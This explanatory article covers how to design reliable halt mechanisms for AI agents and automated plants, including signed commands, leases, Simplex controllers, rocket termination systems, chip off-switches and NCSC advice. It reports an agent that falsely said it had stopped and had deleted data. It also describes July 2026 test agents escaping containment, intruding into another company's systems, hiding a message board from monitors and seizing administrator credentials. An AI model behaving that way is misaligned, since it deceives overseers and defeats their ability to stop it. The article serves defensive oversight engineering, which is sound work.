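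In a *challenge*, the cabinet sends the operator's equipment a fresh random number, which the equipment includes in the signed order. A recording of an old order contains the wrong number, so the cabinet can reject it without an accurate clock or a permanent counter. The method requires a two-way link and time for an extra exchange. Over a local network, the exchange takes milliseconds. A signal between Earth and Mars can take more than 20 minutes each way, so a challenge could delay a command to a spacecraft there by more than 40 minutes.

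Sato's case number works rather like a challenge, because the supervising software issues it and the person signs it. Once someone has decided the case, the software must reject any further decision on it, even one with a valid signature, and record the attempt. Only the supervising software can open a case, so an operator who notices a fault that its triggers missed has no case number to sign, although suspending the agent's wider mission would make the software open a case.

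### Received does not mean stopped

The operator also needs the cabinet to report how far the command got. "Received" means the message arrived, "accepted" means it passed the checks, and "executed" should mean the switches opened. The cabinet can check this last step with a contact that moves with each switch, but a worn switch may still be welded shut on one of its wires. The current meters and the float show whether the pumps have stopped and the water has stopped rising.

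The cabinet should sign its reply with its own key and include the number of the command it is answering. Without the signature, an attacker could block the halt command and send back a false "executed", and the operator would believe the halt had worked while the tank kept filling. The number prevents the attacker from doing the same thing by replaying a genuine reply to an earlier command.

In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash showed that an agent's own acknowledgement is poor evidence that it has complied. Under pressure from a researcher, it announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept responding whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute itself. It also told the researcher that a record of people's names was gone. It had removed the names from its files, but they remained in the current conversation, which the model could still read.

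Sato's draft defines "accepted" more strictly than most. When a person orders the supervising software to terminate an agent's session, the software may answer that it has accepted the decision only after it has revoked the agent's authority to act. If the session was the last one serving a larger mission, the software must also have begun, but need not have finished, revoking the mission's other permissions. It puts the object the agent was working on into its final state only afterwards. An operator who receives the answer therefore knows that the agent has lost its authority, but still has to look at the plant.

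If no answer arrives within, say, ten seconds, she can't tell whether the halt or the reply was lost. She can safely send a second halt with the next counter value, because a halt has no effect on a pump that has already stopped. Meanwhile, the current meters will show whether the first halt worked.

### Signature size on a slow link

A shared-key code is shorter than a signature, but if 20 cabinets hold the same secret key, a thief who opens one can halt all 20. Giving each cabinet its own key prevents this, but the control room must then store 20 secret keys. With signatures, all 20 cabinets can safely hold the same public key.

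The size of the signature rarely matters on a modern network. It can matter on the old radio links that many remote pumping stations use, some of which carry only 1,200 bits a second. The sending time is

time = bytes × 8 ÷ 1,200

Ed25519, a widely used type of signature, takes 64 bytes. Signatures from ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a quantum-resistant standard that the US government approved in 2024, take 2,420 bytes. The last column assumes that interference corrupts one bit in 100,000 at random and that the link has no error correction.

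| Method | Size | Sending time | Chance that interference damages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-key code | 16 bytes | 0.11 seconds | About 0.1% |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 bytes | 0.43 seconds | About 0.5% |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 bytes | 16 seconds | About 18% |

The waterworks allowed one minute for transmission, so a 16-second message would fit. But the sender would have to repeat nearly one message in five, and two repeats would use most of the minute. For a machine that has to stop within ten seconds, the larger signature would be too slow on this link. On a link of one million bits a second, it would take 0.02 seconds, well within both limits.

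Whether the utility needs quantum resistance depends on how long the cabinet will accept the same key. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer, say in 2045, could work out the private key from the public one and sign new halt commands. Forging an old command would achieve nothing because it expired after two minutes, whereas someone who records an encrypted message today may be able to read it once such a computer exists. If staff can replace the cabinet's keys and software before then, an Ed25519 signature is enough for now. The larger signature justifies the 16 seconds it takes if the equipment will sit in a remote station for 25 years with no way to update it, or if a court may need to rely on a signed record decades later.

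A mixed arrangement may suit a slow link better. The utility could protect everyday halts with a shared-key code, which quantum computers threaten much less if the key is long enough, and use ML-DSA-44 for the rare message that replaces the cabinet's keys. A key change can take 16 seconds, or be repeated several times, without harming anyone.

### Authenticated commands already in use

Spacecraft operators have long had reason to worry about forged commands, because nobody can reach a satellite to stop it by hand. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which the major space agencies set common standards, has a protocol for protecting commands on the link between ground and spacecraft. The two ends share secret keys, and each protected message carries an index that identifies the key and settings, a sequence number to prevent replay, and an authentication code.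 The protocol can optionally encrypt commands too, but a halt command usually needs proof of origin rather than secrecy.

MAVLink 2, a protocol that many small drones use to exchange messages with their ground stations, has an optional feature called signing. Despite the name, it uses a shared key. It adds 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the link, six for a timestamp and six for the authentication code. The timestamp must increase with every message on the same link, so it serves as both a clock and a counter. The authentication code is short but has about 281 trillion possible values, so a forger making a thousand guesses a second would need more than 4,000 years on average to hit the right one. MAVLink also allows a drone to accept unsigned messages over a connection that its owner considers secure, such as a USB cable, because a person has to be holding the drone to plug one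 in.

If a company dismisses an employee who is logged in to ten online services, the service that manages her login can send each of the others a signed message that her session is over. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, has defined such events in its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. The underlying internet standard treats the message as a statement of fact rather than a command, so each service decides what to do about it. A service's reply confirms only that it received a valid message, not that it ended the employee's session. The same approach could cut an AI agent off from the services it uses, provided someone then checks that each service closed the session.

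### Proposals for AI agents

None of these protocols specifies how a person should stop an AI agent. Sato proposes a way to do this in a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone may submit a draft there. The IETF's page for the June 2026 version lists it as an individual document that no IETF group has adopted. The September version expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it. An earlier version had only placeholders where the definitions of its six kinds of human decision had been, and a later version restored them. Such gaps are normal in work in progress, but no utility should buy equipment based on this draft.

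According to Sato, Rosenberg's CHEQ, another individual draft, lets an agent choose when to ask a person to confirm an action before carrying it out. Sato's supervising software instead determines when a person must be consulted, though CHEQ could still deliver the question. The software blocks the agent's changes until that person answers, so the agent can't avoid the question by staying quiet.

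One of Sato's rules makes stopping harder than approving. An ordinary approval needs no reason, but a termination order must include a written reason and safety grounds, and the software must reject the order if either is missing. The rule gives investigators a better record, and the delay does less harm than it first appears to, because the agent can't make changes while it waits for a decision. But at the waterworks a paused agent leaves six pumps running. The rule also bars the software from checking the quality of the reason, so an operator in a hurry could type "flood" for both. It would be simpler to stop first and require the explanation within an hour.

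### Whether a halt should need a signature

Some engineers would rather leave the halt open to everyone. A signature check can fail on a genuine order because a clock has drifted, a key has expired or the operator has forgotten her card. That failure blocks a necessary stop, whereas a forged halt usually causes only a delay. Polish railway practice gives this view some support. PKP PLK's president explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that after a radio-stop signal halts the trains, the dispatcher and the driver immediately check with each other whether it was genuine. If it wasn't, the trains move on within minutes.

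The reason to sign halt commands is that an open channel lets people forge them. Once a forger finds that a false command works, he can keep sending it, as the man in Wrocław did for more than a year. After repeated false stops, people learn to restart without looking. A false halt can also injure people, as Perez notes of escalators, and on a rocket the flight-termination command destroys the vehicle.

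A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *n* be the number of remote halts needed each year, *r* the chance that the check wrongly rejects one, and *f* the number of forged halts a year that signing would prevent. With *H* for the damage from a missed halt and *F* for the cost of a false one, signing is worthwhile when

*f* × *F* > *n* × *r* × *H*

The earlier figures were $200,000 for a flood and $2,000 for a needless stop. If the plant needs one remote halt a year and the check wrongly rejects one genuine order in 200, the expected cost is 1 × 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000 a year. Signing then saves money if it prevents more than one forged halt every two years. If poor maintenance raises the rejection rate to one in 20, the expected cost rises to $10,000 a year, and signing saves money only if it prevents more than five forged halts a year.

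Suppose the plant also has a button that stops the pumps without a signature, and that when the signed order fails, someone can reach it in time in nine cases out of ten. The check that rejects one order in 200 then costs only $100 a year, and it pays for itself if it prevents one forgery in 20 years. The strongest argument against signing the remote halt is therefore much weaker at a plant with such a button.

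### Unsigned button, signed halt, signed resume

Many designs settle on a compromise that treats the three commands differently.

| Command | Signature | Reason | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local button | None | The person has to be there | There is no check to fail |
| Remote halt | Required | A forger could be anywhere and stop many plants at once | The pumps keep running, so someone needs another way to stop them |
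| Resume | Required | A forged restart could cause the harm that the halt prevented | The plant stays in its safe state |

The button at the waterworks would interrupt the electrical circuit that lets the agent control the pumps, and the float controller would take over. This requires no message, key or clock. A prankster would have to climb the fence and could halt only one plant. The button should do nothing except halt, because if it could also restart the pumps, it would have the same weakness as the American brake link.

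The two signed commands can use different checks. For the remote halt, the utility could extend the expiry from two minutes to ten to tolerate a badly set clock, and rely on the counter to stop replays. An attacker who delayed the order by ten minutes could then cause at most an unnecessary handover to the float controller later that night. For the resume command, the utility could require a challenge and a second signature from the people entitled to approve a restart. Both take extra time, but restarting the agent isn't urgent while the float controller is keeping the town supplied.

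A remote halt that fails its check can still have a limited effect. The cabinet could sound an alarm at the plant and limit the agent to three pumps for half an hour. If the order was genuine and only the clock was wrong, the tank would fill at a quarter of the speed while someone went to the button. A forger could trigger this restriction repeatedly, so the utility would have to decide whether that is worse than rejecting a genuine halt. It can limit the abuse by restricting the pumps only when a message has a valid signature but the wrong time.

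## Making the stop take effect, with or without a command

A halt command that passes every check has no effect until a device acts on it. At the waterworks, the enforcement point is the set of switches in the locked cabinet. An enforcement point can stop only what passes through it, so its position matters. If the agent could also start pumps through the vendor's maintenance port, a switch on the normal control line would not block that route. The cabinet's switches are on the motors' power supply, so no start command has any effect unless they are closed.

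The agent must also be unable to alter the enforcement point, even if nobody suspects it of hostility. An agent told to keep the tank full may run into a limit on the number of pumps and raise it, as it would change any other setting. Metere argues that if a settings file forbids a dangerous module, a single edit can re-enable it, whereas removing the module from the program makes the dangerous state unreachable. His software reads the setting for strict or permissive mode only at start-up, so a change has no effect until the next restart. An agent that could both edit the setting and restart the program could still get round this, so it should have neither permission.

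### Circuits and timers

The spring-loaded switch described earlier opens when its wire breaks, but other faults can keep it closed. If its contacts weld together, the spring can't separate them, so engineers put two switches in series, either of which can cut the power. The coil can also stay energised after the operator has pressed stop if a damaged cable touches a live wire. Engineers can prevent this with a circuit that holds the switch closed only while it receives a rapidly alternating signal. A live wire supplies a steady voltage, so the switch opens.

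A *watchdog timer* applies the same idea to software. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that opens the switch or restarts the computer if the program doesn't reset it before it reaches zero. With a 30-second watchdog, a frozen agent loses control of the pumps within half a minute. But the agent that misreads 800 cubic metres as 500 is still running, so it would keep resetting the watchdog while the tank overflowed.

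A lease covers that case if the renewals come from the operator's side, because she can then withdraw the agent's permission by sending nothing. If a computer in the control room renews the lease automatically, each renewal shows only that the computer and the link are working, and the operator may be asleep. If she has to press a button herself, a one-minute lease requires 1,440 presses a day, and she will soon press without looking. The utility could let the computer renew a short lease and have the operator renew a separate one every hour.

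### How long a lease should last

Suppose the link between the control room and the cabinet fails 24 times a year for more than one minute, and two of those failures last more than ten minutes. When the lease expires, the cabinet switches the pumps to the float controller.

| | One-minute lease | Ten-minute lease |
|---|---|---|
| False halts a year | 24 | 2 |
| Longest time a fault can run after contact is lost | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
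| Water that six pumps add in that time | 10 cubic metres | 100 cubic metres |
| Yearly cost at $2,000 per false halt | $48,000 | $4,000 |
| Yearly cost at $20 per false halt | $480 | $40 |

Starting from 800 cubic metres, the tank could absorb the extra 100. Starting from 950, it would overflow halfway through the ten-minute lease.

The $2,000 is the cost of a needless stop used earlier. If the float controller works well, a needless handover may cost closer to $20, mainly for the time the operator spends checking the plant and returning control to the agent. The one-minute lease causes 22 more false halts a year, so with *F* for the cost of each and *H* for the cost of a flood, it pays for itself if the number of floods it prevents each year is greater than

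22*F* / *H*

If a flood costs $200,000 and a false halt costs $2,000, the result is 0.22 floods a year, or one every four and a half years. If a false halt costs $20, the result is 0.0022, or one flood in about 450 years. A harmless safe state therefore makes the short lease a hundred times cheaper.

The main reason for a short lease is that one cause can both break the link and make the agent faulty. Lightning can destroy the link and a sensor together, and an intruder may cut the cable before tampering with the agent. Coincidence alone would rarely justify a short lease. With 24 link failures a year, the ten-minute lease lets the agent run without contact for at most 240 minutes a year, so a fault that starts at a random moment has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of falling in that time.

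The control room should renew the lease several times before it expires. If 1% of messages are lost at random and the control room sends only one renewal per one-minute lease, the lease will lapse more than 5,000 times a year. If it sends a renewal every 15 seconds, the lease will lapse only when three in a row are lost, which happens about twice a year.

### A simple controller that takes over

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted one. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the trusted controller when the unproven one is about to cause harm. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used the architecture in pacemakers and advanced aircraft electronics.

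The hard part is deciding when to switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule that asks what would happen if the unproven controller ran for one more interval and the safe one ran from then on. If the cabinet checks the tank once a minute, six pumps could add 10 cubic metres before the next check and another 10 during the minute they take to stop. The agent may therefore continue only while

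level + 10 + 10 ≤ 1,000

which puts the last safe moment to switch at 980 cubic metres. The trip at 900 leaves another 80 for sensor errors and slow switches.

The unproven controller can also be a person. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, takes over from the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its safe controller as a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

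*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the protection holds only if the safe controller and the decision module run correctly in every cycle. If they share a computer with the agent, a crash or a malware infection can disable all three. *S3A* describes a version that puts the first two on a separate chip, so the plant stays safe even if malware takes over the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that duplicate computations remain vulnerable to shared faults, which are common in components that learn from data. A second AI model trained on similar data would therefore be a poor substitute for the float controller.

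A backup can be useful even if nobody has proved it safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally produced unsafe commands. The method suits systems whose motion engineers can predict, unlike an agent that sends e-mail, which has no equivalent of the 980 mark.

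*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the decision module can also return control once the system is safe and stable. This works for a controller that performs poorly but is not faulty. At the waterworks, a faulty agent would regain control each time the level fell and start all six pumps again, so the cabinet should keep the float controller in charge until a person resets it, as ISO requires for emergency stops.

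### Waiting for a safe point or cutting in at once

Some software stops only between steps, when it checks whether anyone has ordered a halt. Other stops end the program immediately, even in the middle of a step. One example is TechTarget's "hard stop", which cuts the agent's network connections, ends its running programs and revokes its keys.

Suppose pump one and another pump are running. To rest pump one, the agent starts pump two, then stops pump one. If the halt takes effect between those actions and no other controller takes over, three pumps stay on and the tank overflows in 80 minutes. A stop that waits for the end of the changeover leaves two pumps running. But if the agent is stuck waiting for pump one to reply, the changeover never ends and the stop never takes effect.

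The float controller can take over the pumps in any state, but it can't fix incomplete records. If the agent orders chlorine and is halted before recording the order, the next program may order it again. TechTarget suggests rolling back transactions that a stop interrupts, so that only the unfinished one is lost. That works inside the utility's own database, but it doesn't cancel an order the supplier has already received.

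Many operating systems combine the two methods. An administrator first sends a signal that lets the program finish tidily, then ends it by force if it has not stopped by a deadline. The cabinet's timer does the same for a motor that is slowing down. The deadline has to fit within the time budget, because waiting 30 seconds while six pumps run adds another 5 cubic metres to the tank.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

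Rocket engineers have to solve most of these problems at once, because a stray rocket can threaten a town and nobody can reach it to switch it off. Large rockets carry a flight termination system, which typically uses explosives to tear the tanks open. The Range Commanders Council's *FTS Commonality*, a standard shared by US test ranges, requires this system to have its own power and work independently of the rest of the vehicle. No single failure may disable it, so builders duplicate the receivers and batteries and mount them as far apart as they can. The receiver must accept an "arm" command before a "terminate" command, and termination cannot be undone.

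Basic receivers respond to combinations of four tones, which anyone with the right transmitter and knowledge of the code could imitate. Orbital's manual for its Antares rocket describes a more secure receiver that uses a code unique to each vehicle. Honeywell's *EFTR80-1* describes a newer receiver that accepts encrypted commands, though its cipher, Triple DES, is old.

A pump stops when it loses power, but a rocket's destruct explosives need power to fire, so a failing battery could leave nobody able to stop the rocket. The ranges' standard includes an optional fail-safe that fires the explosives while enough power remains. If a component can survive a dropout of only one millisecond, the fail-safe has to act after half a millisecond. Another timer starts when the receiver loses the command signal, and the rocket destroys itself when that timer runs out. The timer's length depends on how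 the vehicle performs.

A fail-safe that fires when it receives no signal can destroy a healthy rocket. The standard therefore allows engineers to connect the two receivers so that, when both fail-safes are switched on, neither fires unless both detect a failure. The connection must not block a termination that someone orders. The Range Commanders Council accepts the remaining false terminations if the rocket's owner takes on the risk to the mission and shows that the public stays protected.

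People also make the mistake of stopping a system when the fault is in the equipment monitoring it. O'Callaghan reports in the magazine Aerospace America that a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in 2017 after losing contact with it. The company later traced the loss of contact to a programming error in ground equipment.

### Starship's 40 seconds

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship went off course on its first full test flight. In a letter to the company, the FAA (2023) wrote that the onboard safety system issued a destruct command and that the vehicle broke up after "an unexpected delay". SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the delay at about 40 seconds, according to Foust's *Starship after the dust settles*. Foust writes that controllers sent the command, but SpaceX, like the FAA, says the onboard system issued it.

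According to SpaceX, all the detonators fired as expected. The explosion did not tear the tanks apart quickly enough, and Musk thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped destroy the vehicle. He said the vehicle needed a much longer detonating cord. The FAA closed the investigation with 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system.

Most ranges accept up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. Starship may have met that limit, because the limit covers only the firing of the charges, not the break-up they are supposed to cause. A sensor on the detonators would have indicated success while the rocket was still tumbling in one piece. A faster decision would not have helped much either. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that people typically take three to five seconds to decide on termination and automatic systems take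 milliseconds, but the time saved is small compared with 40 seconds.

### When a system has to keep running

A range can let an uncrewed rocket destroy itself when it loses contact because the debris will fall where it endangers nobody. The same standard sets different rules for remotely piloted aircraft. An aircraft without an autopilot must fall within an evacuated area if it loses its control link. One with an autopilot must be able to keep itself stable, and its designers may have it terminate its flight only if both the ordinary control link and the separate termination link fail.

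A system should keep running without contact when stopping would do more harm than continuing unsupervised, as with a pacemaker. The same would be true of the waterworks if it had no float controller, because a lease that shut down every pump would leave the town without water after 2 hours 40 minutes, and a broken link can take a day to repair. TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses its control connection. At the waterworks, a fixed limit of two pumps would be only a stopgap, since the town draws less water at night.

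### Chips that need a fresh licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes designing the chips that train and run AI models to stop unless they keep receiving permission to operate. This would stop even a chip in an unknown, shielded building, where an order to switch off can't reach it.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or the routing of data. The block sends a random challenge, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that challenge, which the block checks with a public key built into its circuitry. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation, and the operation stops when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip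 powers up. Because it counts operations rather than time, nobody can extend it by changing a clock.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

Petrie reports no prototype, and he expects chipmakers to need years to design such chips and still longer to replace the ones in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls his design the most detailed for a hardware kill switch and describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". Petrie (2024) had earlier proposed doing the licensing in firmware, the software built into a chip. That could work sooner on chips with common security features, but he expected it to be only a partial solution.

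Nvidia, which has a commercial interest because it sells the chips, objects to any such control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and criticises controls that depend on a single point. With thousands of blocks, the control doesn't depend on a single point inside the chip, but it still depends on the authoriser's key outside it. A thief who copied the key could license any chip that relies on it, and if every copy were destroyed, those chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that need several parties' signatures. If three of five parties must sign, a thief needs three keys, but any three parties can also shut down the chips by refusing to sign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions who should control an off-switch and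 how to keep a misaligned AI from using it to shut down other AI systems.

US lawmakers may not require such a switch. The Chip Security Act, a proposed law, would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill forbids mandatory kill switches.

Outages raise the same question as the waterworks' lease. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or even carry the licences in on a storage device. But a three-day licence would let a misused chip run for up to three days after the authoriser stopped renewing it, which is far too slow to stop an agent mid-attack. The harm from a false halt depends on what the chip does. Nvidia points out that its processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where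 a lapsed licence could endanger people. At the waterworks, the agent would stop until the licence arrived, but the float controller would keep the town supplied because it doesn't need an AI chip.

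## Stopping AI agents that plan and delegate

Shutting off the chips that run a model would cut off everyone who uses it. A utility usually needs to stop one agent, which may consist of several programs on different companies' computers. As Perez points out, each company can stop only its own part.

### The model and the agent program

A language model receives text and returns text. An ordinary program, here called the *agent program*, does everything else by repeating a cycle:

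1. It sends the model the task, the results so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns text, which may contain a request such as "start pump five".
3. The agent program reads the request, attaches the key that the tool requires and sends the command.
4. It adds the result to its record and begins again.

The model often runs on its supplier's computers, which serve many customers at once. The task, the record and the keys usually stay with the agent program. If that program can switch to a second supplier when the first is unavailable, the agent can continue working with a different model.

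The halt should therefore act on the programs, which an administrator can end regardless of what the model outputs. A message telling the model to stop only adds text to step 1, and the model may not follow it.

### Five places to stop an agent

| Stopping point | What stops | What can carry on | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process (the running agent program) | The agent's next step | Commands already sent, helpers, scheduled jobs | Whoever runs the computer |
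| Credentials | New access to the services that accept them | Local work, sessions already open | The services that issue and check them |
| Network access | Traffic to and from the agent's computer | Work on that computer and on others | The network's administrator |
| Link to the model | New decisions | Steps that need no model, agents that use another model | The customer or the model's supplier |
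| Delegated work | Each task that someone cancels | Anything the task has already done or passed on | The owner of each service |

Ending the process is usually the quickest way to stop an agent, but many servers restart a failed program automatically. The administrator also has to disable the restart, or the agent may return within seconds. Helpers that run as separate programs can also keep running after the agent that started them stops.

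Revoking credentials can stop copies of the agent that nobody has located, if they use the same credentials. But revocation may not take effect immediately, because many services accept an *access token*, a signed digital pass with an expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If tokens last 60 minutes and the operator revokes one at a random moment, such a service will keep accepting it for 30 minutes on average. The waterworks has 20 minutes before harm occurs, so it would need tokens that last only a few minutes, or a service that checks for revocation on every request.

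A firewall can cut the agent's network access even if the agent has taken over the computer it runs on. But the agent keeps running and may resume its work when someone restores the connection. The operator also needs a separate monitoring connection, because otherwise the block would prevent her from seeing the computer's state.

An agent program that loses its link to the model receives no new commands, but it may still finish a list of ten that the model has already returned. The utility can control this link by routing all traffic between the program and the model through its own gateway. The supplier can also close the utility's account, which affects even helpers on computers the utility doesn't know about, but the operator would first have to reach someone at the supplier.

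Delegated work is the hardest to stop because services differ in how they cancel a task, and some can't cancel one at all. A cancellation also doesn't show how much of the task was finished, so the operator needs each service to report what it had done before it stopped.

### An agent with three helpers and a scheduled job

Suppose the waterworks agent is preparing for a week of maintenance and has divided up the work:

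- Helper A is a separate program on the same server and edits the maintenance plan.
- Helper B runs on a rented cloud computer and buys chlorine with a key that belongs to the utility.
- Helper C belongs to the pump manufacturer and adjusts the pump motors' settings, using the manufacturer's own keys and model.
- A scheduling program on another server will start all six pumps at 02:30.

The operator notices a problem at 02:10, when two pumps are running and the tank is steady at 800 cubic metres. The table shows what remains active as she takes each measure in turn. Helpers A and B rely on the utility's account with an outside model supplier.

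| Measure | Helper A | Helper B | Helper C | 02:30 job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent program | Active | Active | Active | Still scheduled |
| Revoke the utility's keys | Edits local files | Can't buy chlorine | Active | Still scheduled |
| Block the server's network | Finishes steps it already has | Still running | Active | Still scheduled |
| Close the link to the model | No new decisions | No new decisions | Active | Still scheduled |
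| Cancel the remaining work | Ended | Ended | Ended by the manufacturer | Deleted |

After the first four measures, the agent is gone, but the tank will still overflow at 02:50 because the scheduled job can run without the agent, its keys or a model.

The operator should first use the cabinet to switch control of the pumps to the float controller. This also blocks the scheduler's start commands. She still has to deal with the helpers, because she can't cancel a chlorine order or restore a motor setting from the cabinet.

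The operator can cancel only the tasks she knows about. If the only list of helpers is in the agent program's memory, ending the program destroys the list. The utility should therefore use a separate program to start every helper and scheduled job, and to record who owns each one and how to cancel it. If each helper must also renew a lease directly with the control room, even a helper missing from the list will lose its permission to act once renewals stop.

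Delegation also makes stopping agents one at a time less reliable. If an agent starts three helpers, and each new helper starts three more, after three rounds there are 40 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). If each stop works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 40 stop only about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Any agent still running may start more helpers. Operators can instead cut off a gateway or key that all the agents need, which takes a single action but won't affect a helper that has its own gateway or key.

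Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. He would add emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level. In this example, the duty would apply to both the manufacturer and the utility. Without it, the utility would have to negotiate a contract term to ensure that someone answers the phone at 02:10.

### The NCSC's interim advice

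On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorization. According to Infosecurity Magazine, formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" immediately. It adds that, besides stopping the AI process, organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the model. Those controls wouldn't cancel the 02:30 job, so a utility that adopts them still needs its list of delegated work.

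Several of the NCSC's other recommendations make a halt easier to carry out:

- Each agent should have its own identity, so that an administrator can cut it off without locking out a colleague or another agent.
- Credentials should have the shortest workable lifetime. A *proxy*, a program that passes requests on, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it.
- Organisations should separate the agent program, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. A fault in one is then less likely to disable the controls on another.
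- Networks should deny connections by default. The NCSC describes four levels of restriction, from unrestricted access to no external network and a locally hosted model. At the strictest level, the organisation can cut the link to the model without calling a supplier.

The NCSC also wants instructions to specify when an agent must stop and ask for approval, but it warns against relying on prompts alone. During a long task, the agent program may condense earlier text to fit the model's limit and lose an instruction to stop. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions.

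For higher-risk uses, the advice calls for named people to take responsibility and for real-time monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC had told organisations in May to decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it. New Business also reports a recommendation that these people be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". An employee who expects blame for stopping an agent unnecessarily may wait too long.

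The August advice suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company that builds agents, makes a similar point in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. He compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends, and argues that someone must be able to stop it "without a meeting".

The NCSC calls its recommendations provisional because effective practice is likely to change as evidence develops. Another option is to use fewer agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, suggests reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive processes, since this may be less risky than giving them to an agent.

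### Noticing, attributing and stopping the July 2026 intrusion

The NCSC also advises organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute, for example by using network addresses that anyone can look up or putting identifying information in outgoing messages. When agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company did not know whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability.

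The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop the run |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal software store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
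| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has contained |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate one of its tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible |
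| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from that family, which it had found in the meantime |

OpenAI's monitoring produced a useful alert two weeks before the intrusion, and responders discovered that the agents were using the software store as a message board. When more serious damage emerged on 5 July, the incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several such signs.

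Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, since agents in later runs found another way out, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to find out what the agents were doing before allowing more tests. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

The attack was traced to OpenAI's agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and a week after the intrusion ended. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered the connection when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. A clear label on the agents' traffic might have led to a telephone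 call much sooner, although agents that have escaped their controls may not keep the label.

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing the source of the intrusion, because it controlled access to its own systems. But only OpenAI could stop the agents, and they remained active at OpenAI. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

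Once OpenAI knew what to look for, its staff ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July. They also restricted network access and blocked the test from running. Nine days later, they found another version of the model, which shows that a halt can miss part of a system when the inventory is incomplete.

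Credentials caused a similar problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the old credentials could not have prevented this, so the responders also had to replace the key that produced them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an easier task when its monitoring flagged data leaving one of its own test systems on 28 July. The team running the test knew whose agent it was, and the people who received the alert could examine the run directly. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

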